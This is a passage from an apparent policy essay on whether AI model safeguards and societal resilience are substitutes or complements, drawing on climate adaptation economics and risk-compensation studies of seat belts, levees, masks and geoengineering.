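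The example above passes the everyday test but fails the strict one. If the potential loss rises from 1,000 to 8,000, the planner should raise both safeguards and resilience from 9 to 19. But if the loss stays at 1,000 and the price of safeguards halves, the planner should raise safeguards from 9 to 14.9 and cut resilience from 9 to 6.9.

*Adaptation Can Help Mitigation* (Bosello, Carraro and De Cian, 2013) seems to use "complement" in its everyday sense. In its simulations, the best policy is to invest in mitigation early and spend heavily on adaptation a few decades later. The paper concludes that the two are complements, although it also finds that being able to adapt makes mitigation cheaper. A review by Watkiss, Benzie and Klein (2015), *The complementarity and comparability of climate change adaptation and mitigation*, found that definitions differ across the literature. Goemans and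 colleagues, who call societal resilience a complement to controls on AI models, probably also mean that society needs both, which can be true even if each reduces the need for the other.

Ingham and colleagues find that mitigation and adaptation are generally substitutes, but can be complements in the strict sense if the amount of mitigation affects the cost of adaptation. Similarly, an AI developer's monitoring of accounts for misuse could make each hospital's defences cheaper to build if the developer told hospitals which attacks to expect.

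Thresholds are another possible cause. Yohe and Strzepek (2007), in *Adaptation and mitigation as complementary tools*, studied flooding along the Brahmaputra and Ganges rivers. They find that mitigation makes adaptation better at keeping floods within tolerable limits when the climate changes smoothly and manageably, but may temporarily make adaptation less productive when the effects vary over time.

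A threshold could matter for AI. Suppose a security team can handle 10 attacks a week and 100 arrive. Hiring enough staff to handle 20 would still leave it overwhelmed. If safeguards cut the number of attacks to 15, the same hiring would let the team handle all of them, so the safeguards make the extra staff more valuable. But if safeguards cut the number to 5, the team can handle them without hiring, so safeguards and extra staff are substitutes again.

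Uncertainty can also make mitigation and adaptation complements rather than substitutes, at least for large decisions that are hard to reverse. *Implications of a lowered damage trajectory for mitigation* models mitigation as a single commitment that a planner can make now or postpone while damage rises unpredictably. Adaptation that reduces damage proportionately also makes it less variable, so the planner gains less by waiting for more information. If this effect is strong enough, more adaptation leads to more mitigation. When adaptation instead slows the growth of damage, the two are always substitutes in this model.

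### When safeguards fail

If a planner spends 9 on each measure and the safeguards then fail completely, perhaps because someone steals a model's weights and strips out its refusals, the loss is 100 instead of 10. In a world without safeguards, the planner would have spent 30.6 on resilience, and that much would have limited the loss to 31.6.

Ordinary leaks are already in the formula, since a tenth of the loss gets through when *s* is 9. A total failure is a separate possibility, and the planner should prepare for it according to how likely it is. At a probability of 20%, the expected loss becomes

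(0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1000) / (1 + *r*) = 280 / (1 + *r*)

and the best *r* rises from 9 to 15.7. This is still only about half of what the planner would spend without safeguards.

| Situation | Safeguards | Resilience | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0 | 30.6 | 31.6 | 62.2 |
| Safeguards always work | 9 | 9 | 10 | 28 |
| 20% chance of failure, planner allows for it | 9 | 15.7 | 16.7 | 41.5 |
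| 20% chance of failure, planner ignores it | 9 | 9 | 28 | 46 |

Ignoring the risk that safeguards fail leaves society worse off by 4.5 on average. This loss comes from overrating the safeguards, since a planner who had the same ones and judged them accurately would avoid it. A planner who assumes safeguards never fail still does better than one with no safeguards, but would do worse if the true chance of failure were above about 38%. A planner who knows the true chance benefits from the same safeguards as long as that chance is below about 71%.

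The same arithmetic applies to dangers that safeguards do not affect, such as attacks by people who use no AI or who use an open-weight model without refusals. The best *r* at *s* = 9 is again 15.7 if these dangers make up 20% of the potential loss, and 22.5 if they make up half.

*Adaptation and Mitigation* (Tol 2003), an earlier version of the 2005 paper, makes a similar point about malaria. Climate change is one more reason to develop a malaria vaccine, but people would want the vaccine almost as much without it. Much of what protects a society against AI misuse would likewise be almost as valuable without that threat. Hospitals need offline copies of their records because of ordinary crime and accidents, so better safeguards on AI models justify only a small cut in spending on those copies, and a large cut would be a sign that someone had overrated the safeguards.

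### Safeguards as a delay

The discussion so far has treated safeguards as reducing the loss permanently, but restrictions on an AI model often only postpone it. In *Policy tradeoffs under risk of abrupt climate change*, Tsur and Zemel (2015) describe mitigation of sudden, catastrophic climate change as a way to delay the event or perhaps prevent it, and adaptation as a way to limit the damage if it comes. Toner's adaptation buffer applies much the same idea to AI.

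Suppose that a restriction holds back a dangerous capability for *T* months, and that society builds resilience at a rate *g* during that time. When the capability arrives, the share of the loss that society avoids is

*gT* / (1 + *gT*)

At a rate of 0.05 a month, society avoids half the loss after 20 months and two-thirds after 40. If nobody builds anything, *g* is zero and the delay only postpones the loss.

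An extra month of delay increases the share avoided by *g* / (1 + *gT*)². To see whether faster building makes that month more valuable, one differentiates again, this time with respect to *g*:

(1 − *gT*) / (1 + *gT*)³

The denominator is always positive, so the sign depends on whether *gT* is above or below 1. Below 1, delay and building speed are complements, because a faster builder gets more done in each extra month. Above 1, they are substitutes. A faster builder still gets more done, but has already avoided so much of the loss that additional work matters less.

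For example, extending a restriction from 6 months to 12 raises the share avoided by about 9 percentage points in a country that builds at a rate of 0.02 a month, and by 13 points in one that builds twice as fast. At much higher rates, doubling the rate reduces the gain, from 16 points at 0.2 a month to 12 at 0.4.

Time and effort switch from reinforcing each other to replacing each other when society can avoid exactly half of the loss. That threshold depends on the formula, and a different formula would move it. The general pattern, that time and effort reinforce each other while preparations are at an early stage, is more believable. Bengio and colleagues judge current efforts to be uneven and largely untested, which suggests that many societies are at that stage with AI. If so, a restriction is a reason for them to prepare faster.

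If people relax instead, like the hospitals in the earlier example, and build half as fast, they end up with the same protection despite having twice as long. Whether slowing down is a mistake depends on the costs. A trained response team costs about the same to set up whether it has six months to work or twelve, so a longer delay makes it a better investment. But if the cost depends only on how much gets built, a planner may reasonably build more slowly and aim for the same level of protection.

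### Fixed budgets and separate decisions

The planner in these examples can always fund a measure that is worth its cost. With a fixed budget, however, every unit spent on safeguards leaves one less for resilience, even if the two are strict complements. Tol (2005) describes such competition between mitigation and "facilitative adaptation", meaning government action that helps households, companies and local authorities adapt.

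Whether such a transfer does harm depends on how well funded each measure already is. With a budget of 18 and the formula from the first example, the expected loss is 52.6 if the planner puts everything into resilience. Moving half of the money to safeguards reduces the loss to 10, but moving the other half brings it back to 52.6.

Tol's 2003 paper compares spending a dollar on cutting emissions with spending it on development aid, which makes poor countries better able to adapt. The aid would reduce climate damage more in Africa and Latin America, but not in Asia. The result for Africa changes under some assumptions.

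Mitigation might take resources from adaptation even when the two don't share a budget. Tol and Hadi Dowlatabadi calculated that the emission cuts rich countries agreed to in the Kyoto Protocol would reduce malaria deaths due to climate change by about 4%. But if the cuts also slowed growth in rich countries, and therefore in Africa, Africa would have less money for health care and those deaths would rise by about 4% instead. Tol calls the numbers very uncertain, and his main concern is that mitigation could increase the harm it is meant to reduce.

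Tol thinks, though, that mitigation and adaptation are usually hard to trade off, because different people decide on them. National governments negotiate over emissions, while farmers, water managers and households do most of the adapting. These two groups also plan for different periods. AI has a similar division. Developers pay for filters and utilities pay for their own network security, so no single planner compares the last dollar spent on each.

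When different actors decide how much to spend on safeguards and on resilience, safeguards are less likely to take money directly from resilience, but no single planner can correct a bad balance between the two. *Using markets to adapt to climate change* notes that people generally have stronger incentives to adapt than to cut emissions, because they benefit directly from their own adaptation. Yet the evidence so far suggests that communities are not systematically adapting to recent climate changes.

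Ihori and McGuire find that poor coordination can lead damage reduction to displace prevention even within one government. Suppose the island's food agency can store food on fair terms, meaning that what it puts away in dry years equals what it expects to hand out in floods. It will store enough to make a flood year as comfortable as a dry one. The dike agency then sees no benefit in fewer floods and builds nothing, overlooking that fewer floods would let the food agency put away less food.

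If a generous public fund compensated every victim of AI-assisted fraud, an AI regulator might wrongly see little reason to demand better safeguards, even though fewer frauds would make the fund cheaper to run. Better safeguards would save less on equipment such as backup pumps, which cost about as much to install whether attacks come every year or once a decade.

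## Whether feeling protected makes people take less care

A planner who forgets that safeguards can fail buys too little resilience. People who have never calculated how much resilience they need may make the same mistake because they feel safer. This is an example of risk compensation, in which people who feel better protected take less care and so offset some of the protection. A hospital might put off fixing its network, for example, because its managers believe that AI models refuse to help hackers. Economists and psychologists have tested the general idea for half a century, mostly in studies of road safety.

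### From better brakes to a target level of risk

The idea that feeling protected makes people take less care is older than the tests of it. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter from a book on traffic safety, quotes a passage from the late 1930s about brakes. According to the passage, better brakes shorten a car's stopping distance, but the driver soon learns the new distance and leaves the same relative margin as before, so the brakes alone make driving no safer.

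In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman applied this idea to regulation. He argued that car safety rules reduce the harm a driver can expect from an accident. Drivers weigh that harm against the time they save by driving fast, so when it falls, a little more speed becomes worthwhile. Peltzman found evidence of some increase in risk-taking after the rules came in, and concluded that extra deaths among people outside cars offset the lives saved inside them.

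Suppose a device halves the harm that each crash does to the people in the car. If they drive as before, their expected harm falls by 50%. If they drive faster and have 20% more crashes, it falls by only 40%, a partial offset that loses them a fifth of the benefit. If they have twice as many crashes, the offset is full, and with any more than that they are worse off than without the device. The device doesn't protect pedestrians, so more crashes mean more harm to them. Many studies therefore look for risk compensation in the deaths of pedestrians and cyclists.

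In 1982 Gerald Wilde, a professor at Queen's University in Canada, made a stronger claim, known as risk homeostasis. He argued that people have a target level of risk, at which they expect the greatest net benefit from what they are doing. The target is above zero, because avoiding all risk on the road would mean never travelling. If a safety measure pushes risk below the target, people take more risks until they are back at it. A measure would therefore make them safer for long only if it lowered the target.

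Even if people balance risk against other goals, which is a reasonable premise, they need not give up all the safety they gain from a protection. A driver with a new seat belt may drive somewhat faster and still be safer than before, just as a tenant whose rent falls may spend part of the money and save the rest. Evidence is needed to determine how much of the benefit people give up.

### Seat belts and racing cars

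*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimated that safety changes in Formula One racing from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, because drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. But racing drivers gain far more from a little extra speed than commuters do, so the result may not hold for ordinary driving.

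Evidence on ordinary drivers was disputed from the start. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) pointed to studies that had found large reductions in deaths, and noted that Peltzman relied on trends in published fatality data. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found that less careful driving offset part of the safety gain, but concluded that the engineering benefits appeared to far outweigh this effect. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting effect.

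According to Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), most tests up to then had found that drivers took at least some extra risks when cars became safer. But these tests used totals for whole countries or states, which cannot show whether the drivers who got safer cars were the ones who took more risks.

Seat-belt laws allow a better comparison, because American states adopted them at different times. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data on belt use and deaths across all US jurisdictions. They found that belts reduced deaths, though by significantly less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that wearing them made drivers less careful.

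In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) reproduced these results for 1983–1997 and extended the data to 2019. They compared deaths per mile driven before and after each state's law, allowing for lasting differences between states and for changes that affected the whole country. Laws that let police stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in vehicles by 5% to 9%. Weaker laws, which police could enforce only after stopping a driver for something else, had smaller and less certain effects.

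If belted drivers had become more dangerous, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen, but in the main models they did not. When Anderson and colleagues weighted states by population, three of four models did show a rise after states moved from a weak belt law to a strong one. Riskier driving may therefore have offset some of the laws' benefit, but deaths inside vehicles clearly fell, which rules out the full offset that Wilde's theory predicts.

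In a Dutch road experiment, researchers asked people who habitually refused seat belts to wear them. With the belt on, the drivers went faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later, according to *Does feeling safe make us more reckless?* in the trade magazine ISHN. People who refuse belts may not be typical, and the article concludes that taking less care does not cancel the benefit of protection.

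### Helmets and masks

The case for risk compensation is weaker for bicycle helmets. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen did not support the hypothesis, three had mixed results and two supported it. Both supporting studies came from the same British laboratory. One found that motorists left a cyclist less room when he wore a helmet. The other measured how far people inflated a balloon on a computer screen, a task very different from riding in traffic.

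Many of the 23 studies compared people who wear helmets with people who do not. Cautious people are probably more likely to own a helmet, so these comparisons could miss a helmet's effect on how carefully someone rides. Only three studies observed the same riders first without a helmet and then with one, and none supported the hypothesis that helmets make riders less careful.

One of those three, *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* (2011), tested 35 volunteers. Those who normally wore helmets rode more slowly without one, while the others rode at about the same speed with or without one. Esmaeilikia and colleagues argue that this is not risk compensation, because slowing down after losing protection does not prove that people speed up after gaining it. The result still matters for AI, because anyone who wants to loosen safeguards so that organisations protect themselves better is assuming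 that organisations will respond to losing protection as the regular helmet wearers did, by taking more care.

Results for face masks during the Covid-19 pandemic were more mixed. In *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021) used location data from smart devices and the differing dates of mask orders across US states and counties. After an order, people spent on average 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home and visited some businesses more often, especially restaurants. People did take less care, but Yan and colleagues could not say whether transmission rose or fell overall, so it is unknown how much of the masks' protection this offset.

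Other studies measured how far apart people stood. *No evidence that mask-wearing in public places elicits risk compensation behavior* (Liebst, Ejbye-Ernst and colleagues, 2022) analysed street video from two Dutch cities, where masks were required only in certain areas, and found no sign that people wearing masks kept less distance. *Face masks increase compliance with physical distancing recommendations during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Seres, Balleyer and colleagues, 2021), a field experiment, found that masks increased distance. Another field experiment, *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, found that masks reduced distance, but that this offset at most part of their protection.

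These findings conflict less than they seem to, because people respond to one mask when deciding how close to stand to someone, but to the expectation that everyone will wear one when deciding whether to go to a restaurant. The review *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* finds the evidence on movement inconclusive, with more of it pointing to an increase after mandates than to a decrease. It suggests that people felt safer leaving home because they expected others to cover their faces. Safeguards on AI models similarly protect a hospital by restricting what other people can do.

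Protection can also make people more careful. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) describe two groups of delivery drivers who met the same safety target. The drivers who had chosen the target themselves also began to use their turn signals and seat belts more. Garza and colleagues attribute this to the feeling of personal choice, and they give the same explanation for a finding that people who voluntarily wore masks outdoors also kept a greater distance from others. However, those people may already have been more cautious. Hospitals don't choose the safeguards on someone else's AI model, so they are unlikely to benefit from this effect.

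### Hedlund's four conditions

In a lecture published in 2000, the road safety researcher James Hedlund reviewed the evidence on risk compensation and set out four conditions that make it more likely:

- **Visibility.** People know that the measure exists.
- **Effect.** They feel that it changes something for them.
- **Motive.** They have something to gain by behaving differently.
- **Control.** They have enough control over what happens to act on that motive.

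The four conditions help explain why the results differ so much. A Formula One driver knows about each improvement to the car, feels its effect, wants to win and controls the speed, so all four hold strongly. Most cyclists know they are wearing a helmet but have little to gain from riding recklessly. If a manufacturer strengthens a car's frame and the driver never hears about it, the first condition fails. These are rules of thumb, though, and it's easy to fit them to results already known.

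### Protection that someone else provides

Flood defences are a closer comparison to AI safeguards than seat belts, which drivers put on themselves. Hospitals and utilities rely on AI developers for safeguards, just as households usually rely on a public authority to build flood defences and then decide how else to protect themselves.

When a levee makes a floodplain seem safe, people build more there, so more houses flood if the levee fails. Researchers call this extra building the "levee effect." In *A Flood of Construction*, Georgic and Klaiber (2022) compared housing development in places that gained a levee and places that had none, before and after the levees were built. New levees raised the rate of development by more than 50%, and the effect faded but lasted for decades.

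Levees in one district on the Mississippi prevented $51 million in flood damage a year, according to a study reported by UC Davis. But when levees overflow or fail, the long-term damage can be far worse than if nobody had built them. People gain from living on land that has become safer, so building more there can be reasonable. It is a mistake if they misjudge the remaining danger or expect others to pay for the damage.

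Flood insurance is closer to the kind of precaution people might drop when they feel protected. Vinnakota and Ziff (2023), in *Levees*, found that building levees reduced take-up of flood insurance by 20%. Their main sample has 165 levees, and they used differences in completion dates to separate each levee's effect from wider trends in insurance.

The study also separates construction from accreditation, the later step in which the federal government certifies a levee. Construction lowers flood risk but does not by itself change insurance prices. Accreditation lowers prices and relaxes the requirement that some homeowners buy insurance. Insurance take-up fell after construction and did not change further after accreditation, so households seem to have responded to the levee itself.

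Part of that response was probably sensible, since insurance becomes worse value when the danger falls and the price does not. Vinnakota and Ziff do not measure how large a drop in insurance would have been justified, but they cite interviews and similar evidence that homeowners systematically misunderstand the risk that remains behind a levee. This suggests that some of the drop was a mistake.

Unlike a levee, disaster aid pays people after a loss instead of preventing one. *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?* (Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2018) studied US households from 2000 to 2011. On average, federal grants reduced the flood coverage people bought the next year by $4,000 to $5,000. This was more than the average flood grant of $2,984 but only about 3% of average coverage. Low-interest government loans had no systematic effect.

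The grants did not change how many people had insurance, probably because the government requires recipients to buy a policy. Kousky and colleagues do not know what would happen without that rule. In Hedlund's terms, the rule took away some of the households' control. They could still choose how much insurance to buy, and they bought less.

Simply comparing aid and insurance would mislead, because places with more insurance need less aid. An earlier paper on Florida by the same researchers, *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Private Demand for Insurance?* (2013), describes one way around this problem. Past research had found that more federal aid flows in election years and to politically important places. The researchers therefore predicted aid from election timing, whether a county was a swing county, and which party had won it last time, then estimated how insurance changed with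 the predicted aid. This isolates the effect of aid as long as a county's political importance does not affect demand for flood insurance in some other way.

In Florida, each extra $1,000 in the average grant reduced average insurance coverage by $5,322 to $6,350. Coverage fell by nearly $18,700 in the quarter of postal areas with the largest average grants, but rose by more than $20,500 in the quarter with the smallest. Kousky and colleagues suggest that people who get little help realise they need insurance. People may therefore do more to protect themselves when they can see that the protection they are given is disappointing.

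*Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* found that federal payouts in a county increased the number of flood policies by 5.2% the following year and their total value by 4.6%. This does not necessarily contradict crowding out, because the requirement to insure could explain the additional policies, and the average policy became about 0.6% smaller.

Governments may respond to outside help in a similar way. *Solving Congress's Samaritan's Dilemma*, from the Cato Institute, cites a study of 5,089 natural disasters in 81 developing countries, which found that past foreign aid weakened recipients' incentives to take protective measures. Cato is a libertarian think tank that argues against public disaster aid, so it has reason to pick studies with this result.

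### People and organisations that use AI

No published study appears to have measured whether people or organisations take fewer precautions because AI models have safeguards. Evidence from roads and floods makes it plausible that they would take somewhat less care, but unlikely that this would cancel the safeguards' whole benefit. That evidence can't be used to estimate the size of the effect for AI. The best available way to judge who might take less care is to check who meets Hedlund's conditions.

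People who use AI models come close to meeting all four conditions. They can see a model refuse a request, and many will conclude that the developer has taken care of safety. They save time by not checking its answers or by letting it act unsupervised, and they are often free to do so. For example, a company might give an AI agent wide access to its files because the supplier advertises a filter against malicious instructions. An attacker who gets past the filter could then reach more files than if the company had limited the agent's access.

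Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on the history of industrial disasters in *Unsafe at any AUC* to warn that people who accept a manufacturer's assurance that a component rarely fails get a false sense of control. They see a similar danger when AI companies leave safety to filters and to separate models that check for unsafe behaviour. They also argue that people make poor backups for automated systems because they become complacent and lose track of what is happening when they are not in active control. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a person in 2018 while a safety driver sat behind the wheel.

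This argument is by analogy, and no one's response to safeguards on an AI model was measured. It also concerns people who work with the automated system. But a hospital that has never used a particular model can still be attacked by someone using it, and its staff have much less reason to think about that model's filters.

### Developers who release faster

AI developers may meet Hedlund's conditions more fully than users do. They know what safeguards they have, test how well those safeguards work, earn money from releasing better models and decide when to release them. If a company lifted a restriction like Anthropic's on Mythos because it had a better filter, the public would receive part of the filter's benefit as wider access instead of lower risk. This might be worthwhile, just as faster travel can be worth some danger. But a developer, like a driver on a street full of pedestrians,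 bears only part of the harm, so it may take more risk than is good for everyone else.

In a model by Robert Trager and colleagues, developers can respond to safety research by taking more risk even when they have no competitors, and competition often makes the effect larger. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* summarises the model. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* uses it to explore whether AI systems would be safer after a breakthrough that let every developer align many of them with little loss of performance. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) applies similar reasoning to two states, whose willingness to cut corners on safety may depend on how much each knows, how much performance they must give up for safety, and how hostile they are to each other.

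*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) shows how more resources can lead to less safety. In its model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance makes a developer more likely to win the race, but may also make its system harder to keep safe. If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by *c*, its safety changes by a factor of *c* to the power α − θβ, where α is how strongly safety responds to safety spending, β is how strongly performance responds to performance spending, and θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Safety therefore falls as spending grows if θβ is greater than α.

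If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, a developer that quadruples both kinds of spending multiplies its safety by about 0.71. Safety in the model is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a developer that starts with odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance, ends with an 86% chance. If θ is 0.5 instead, the same increase in spending raises the chance to about 93%. Jensen and colleagues find that when two identical developers compete, cheaper computing reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β. They study the price of computing, not the quality of safeguards, but the danger is similar because developers can offset a safety gain by building more capable systems.

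The order of decisions matters too. If a developer has already fixed its release plans, safety work by outsiders can only help, but a developer that sees the work first can adjust its plans to take advantage of it. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that such reasoning explains how the effect could occur and does not establish that it occurs in any particular field. To find out whether it occurs in AI, researchers would need developers' internal records of release decisions, including any cases where a new safeguard led a company to launch earlier.

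### Hospitals, utilities and DNA suppliers

When an AI model refuses to help someone attack a hospital, the hospital has no way to see the refusal, whereas homeowners can see a levee. The hospital's security staff may not know which model an attacker tried, what safeguards that model had or whether they worked. Hedlund's first condition is therefore only weakly met for most organisations outside the AI industry. Managers can still learn about safeguards from the news, and a widely reported restriction such as the one on Mythos might affect them more than a better filter that they never hear about.

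The second condition is also weakly met. Hospitals and water utilities face many attacks carried out without AI, so they cannot easily tell whether better safeguards have made a difference. A DNA supplier may know more, because the risk that someone could use its products to make a pathogen is a well-known reason for safeguards on AI models. But safeguards don't change its everyday business much, since nearly all its customers are honest with or without them.

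The motive to take fewer precautions, by contrast, is strong. Security staff, new equipment and checks on customers all cost money, so a manager may welcome an excuse to cut them. But the manager has less control when a law, an insurer or a large customer requires a precaution, because the organisation cannot easily drop it. The rule for disaster aid kept American households insured in a similar way.

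Precautions could also weaken even if no one knew about the safeguards. Vinnakota and Ziff cite research showing that people buy more insurance after experiencing a flood or seeing one in the media, but only for a short time. If safeguards prevent some attacks, managers will have fewer alarming incidents to remind them of the danger. Hospitals will probably still get reminders from ordinary cybercrime, but DNA suppliers may go years without a serious incident, so their caution depends more on rules and habit.

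Even a small loss of care could matter, because a hospital's defences protect it against every kind of attacker, while AI safeguards affect only some of them. Suppose 20% of attacks on a hospital rely on AI models with safeguards, and better safeguards stop half of those. The hospital then faces 10% fewer attacks. If it takes less care as a result, and each remaining attack becomes about 11% more likely to succeed, the number of successful attacks returns to its original level. If all the attacks had relied on such models, each remaining attack would have to become twice as likely to succeed to cancel the benefit.

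A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give accurate information about AI safeguards to a random half of a large group of security managers, then compare how quickly the two halves patched their systems and how much they spent over the following year. A survey alone would be less convincing, since managers may not admit to taking less care, or even notice it.

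## Whether attention to one remedy reduces support for another

Hospitals rarely see AI safeguards in action, but voters, officials and researchers read about them in the news. If these readers conclude that AI companies have the problem under control, support for preparedness could fall even if hospitals stayed as careful as before. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly. The closest experiments concern competing worries about AI and competing remedies for climate change.

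### Warnings of extinction and concern about present harms

Some critics argue that talk of AI causing human extinction distracts people from harms it already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants were American in the first and third experiments, and half American and half British in the second.

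Some participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

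The headlines about existential risk made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the critics are right, concern about immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. Mostly it did not:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after reading about existential risk | Significant after correction for multiple tests? |
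|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | First, 3,000 people | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | Third, 4,800 people | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second, 3,000 people | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third, 4,800 people | +0.07 | No |
| Impact (1–10) | Second, 3,000 people | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact (1–10) | Third, 4,800 people | +0.11 | No |

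The only decrease, in the perceived impact of immediate harms, is also the largest change in the table. It narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, a more cautious claim than their paper's title.

It isn't surprising that worries about AI mostly don't displace each other. Someone who learns of a new danger from AI has little reason to think the other dangers are smaller, and may come to trust the technology less in general. Causes are more likely to conflict when they draw on one fixed budget, or when reducing one danger makes another worse. For example, keeping powerful AI in few hands might reduce misuse but increase the danger of concentrated power.

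Warnings of extinction from AI got a lot of press coverage in the spring of 2023, but later events also give little sign that they distracted from AI's other harms. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. An analysis of Google searches found that interest in existential risk had no clear effect on interest in most current harms or the people who campaign against them, although it was associated with fewer searches about copyright. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November was a partial exception, since three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk.

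This record cannot show what would have happened without the warnings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT increased interest and investment in AI, which led to more concern about existential risk. The same boom could have raised funding for work on current harms, hiding any loss the warnings caused.

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the essay claiming that nonproliferation directs attention away from better defences, used to believe the distraction argument. In response to Hoes and Gilardi's paper, he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He added that campaigners on existential risk and on current harms had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. His change of mind doesn't contradict the essay, which is about two remedies rather than two dangers.

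Hoes and Gilardi's result is weak evidence about safeguards because their headlines gave people more to worry about, whereas news of a safeguard may reassure them. They also tested for distraction by asking how dangerous AI seemed, not how much people would pay to reduce the danger. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the finding is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

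### A painless remedy and a costly one

Three behavioural scientists studied competing remedies in six experiments, mostly on climate policy. The costly remedy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The painless one was a nudge, a policy that steers people's choices without forbidding anything. It required electricity companies to enrol households in a green energy plan unless the households opted out.

In the first experiment, 201 people imagined they were policymakers. When they could adopt the tax or nothing, 70% chose the tax. When they could also adopt the nudge, only 55% chose the tax, although they could choose both. In a larger repeat, the drop was smaller, from 72% to 63%, and narrowly missed statistical significance.

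The green energy nudge cut support for the tax from 45% to 26%. To test whether people simply dislike adopting two policies at once, the researchers instead offered some participants a nudge that enrolled workers in a pension plan by default, and support for the tax was 44%. People therefore seem to have wanted the tax less because they felt that the green energy nudge had already dealt with the problem.

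The order of the questions also affected support for the tax, which was 61% among people who considered it first and 43% among those who had just considered the nudge. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge. The researchers then surveyed 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked on public policy. Support for the tax fell from 76% to 59% when the nudge came first, so professional training does not seem to prevent the effect.

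Some of this could be justified, since a nudge that cuts emissions slightly reduces the need for the tax. But participants generally made the serious mistake of rating the nudge at least as effective as the tax. In the last experiment, support for the tax was 70% when it came first and 60% when the nudge came first. When the researchers introduced the nudge first but explained how little it would achieve, support for the tax was 72%, and the nudge remained about as popular as before. Telling people that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes worked equally well.

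Mistaken beliefs were only part of the explanation, because the nudge also lowered support among people who knew that the tax was more effective. The researchers suspect that people who want to avoid a cost readily accept a cheap alternative, unless someone points out its limits while they are deciding.

For taxpayers, safeguards on AI models resemble the nudge, because AI companies pay for their own filters while protecting public hospitals takes public money. If the comparison holds, asking people about safeguards first would reduce their support for funding hospital security, but asking about hospital security first would not reduce their support for safeguards. In that case, developers could also prevent much of the drop in support by saying plainly how often their safeguards fail.

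The comparison is imperfect, though, because good safeguards may prevent a large share of AI misuse, which would make some loss of support for other measures reasonable. The participants were also making hypothetical decisions, with no lobbyists, budgets or colleagues to consider.

### Solar geoengineering

Hearing about a remedy can also alarm people. *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (2015) contrasts two hypotheses. The first, a version of risk compensation, is that people who learn they can adapt to climate change see less need to prevent it. The second, risk salience, is that learning how people must adapt reminds them how bad the effects will be, so they want more prevention.

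Researchers have looked for both reactions to solar geoengineering, a set of proposals for cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Reflecting sunlight would not remove the carbon dioxide that causes the warming, so many people fear that the public will treat it as a reason to stop cutting emissions. Researchers call this risk moral hazard, a term from insurance.

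In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024), 2,284 Americans each read three short texts and earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about them. One text was about solar geoengineering, ordinary ways of cutting emissions, or racism, depending on the participant. The other two, on abortion and gene editing, helped to hide the study's purpose. Participants could then give their earnings to a climate charity and follow a link to a climate petition.

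Participants who had read about geoengineering behaved much like the others. About 15% in each group gave to the climate charity and about 16% opened the petition. Average support for a carbon tax was 3.71 out of 5 after the text on geoengineering and 3.80 after the text on racism, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also tested how large an effect their data could rule out. They could exclude a change of 5 percentage points or more in the share of people who gave to the climate charity, but not a fall of 2 points. With only 15% of people giving, a fall of that size would mean losing about one donor in seven.

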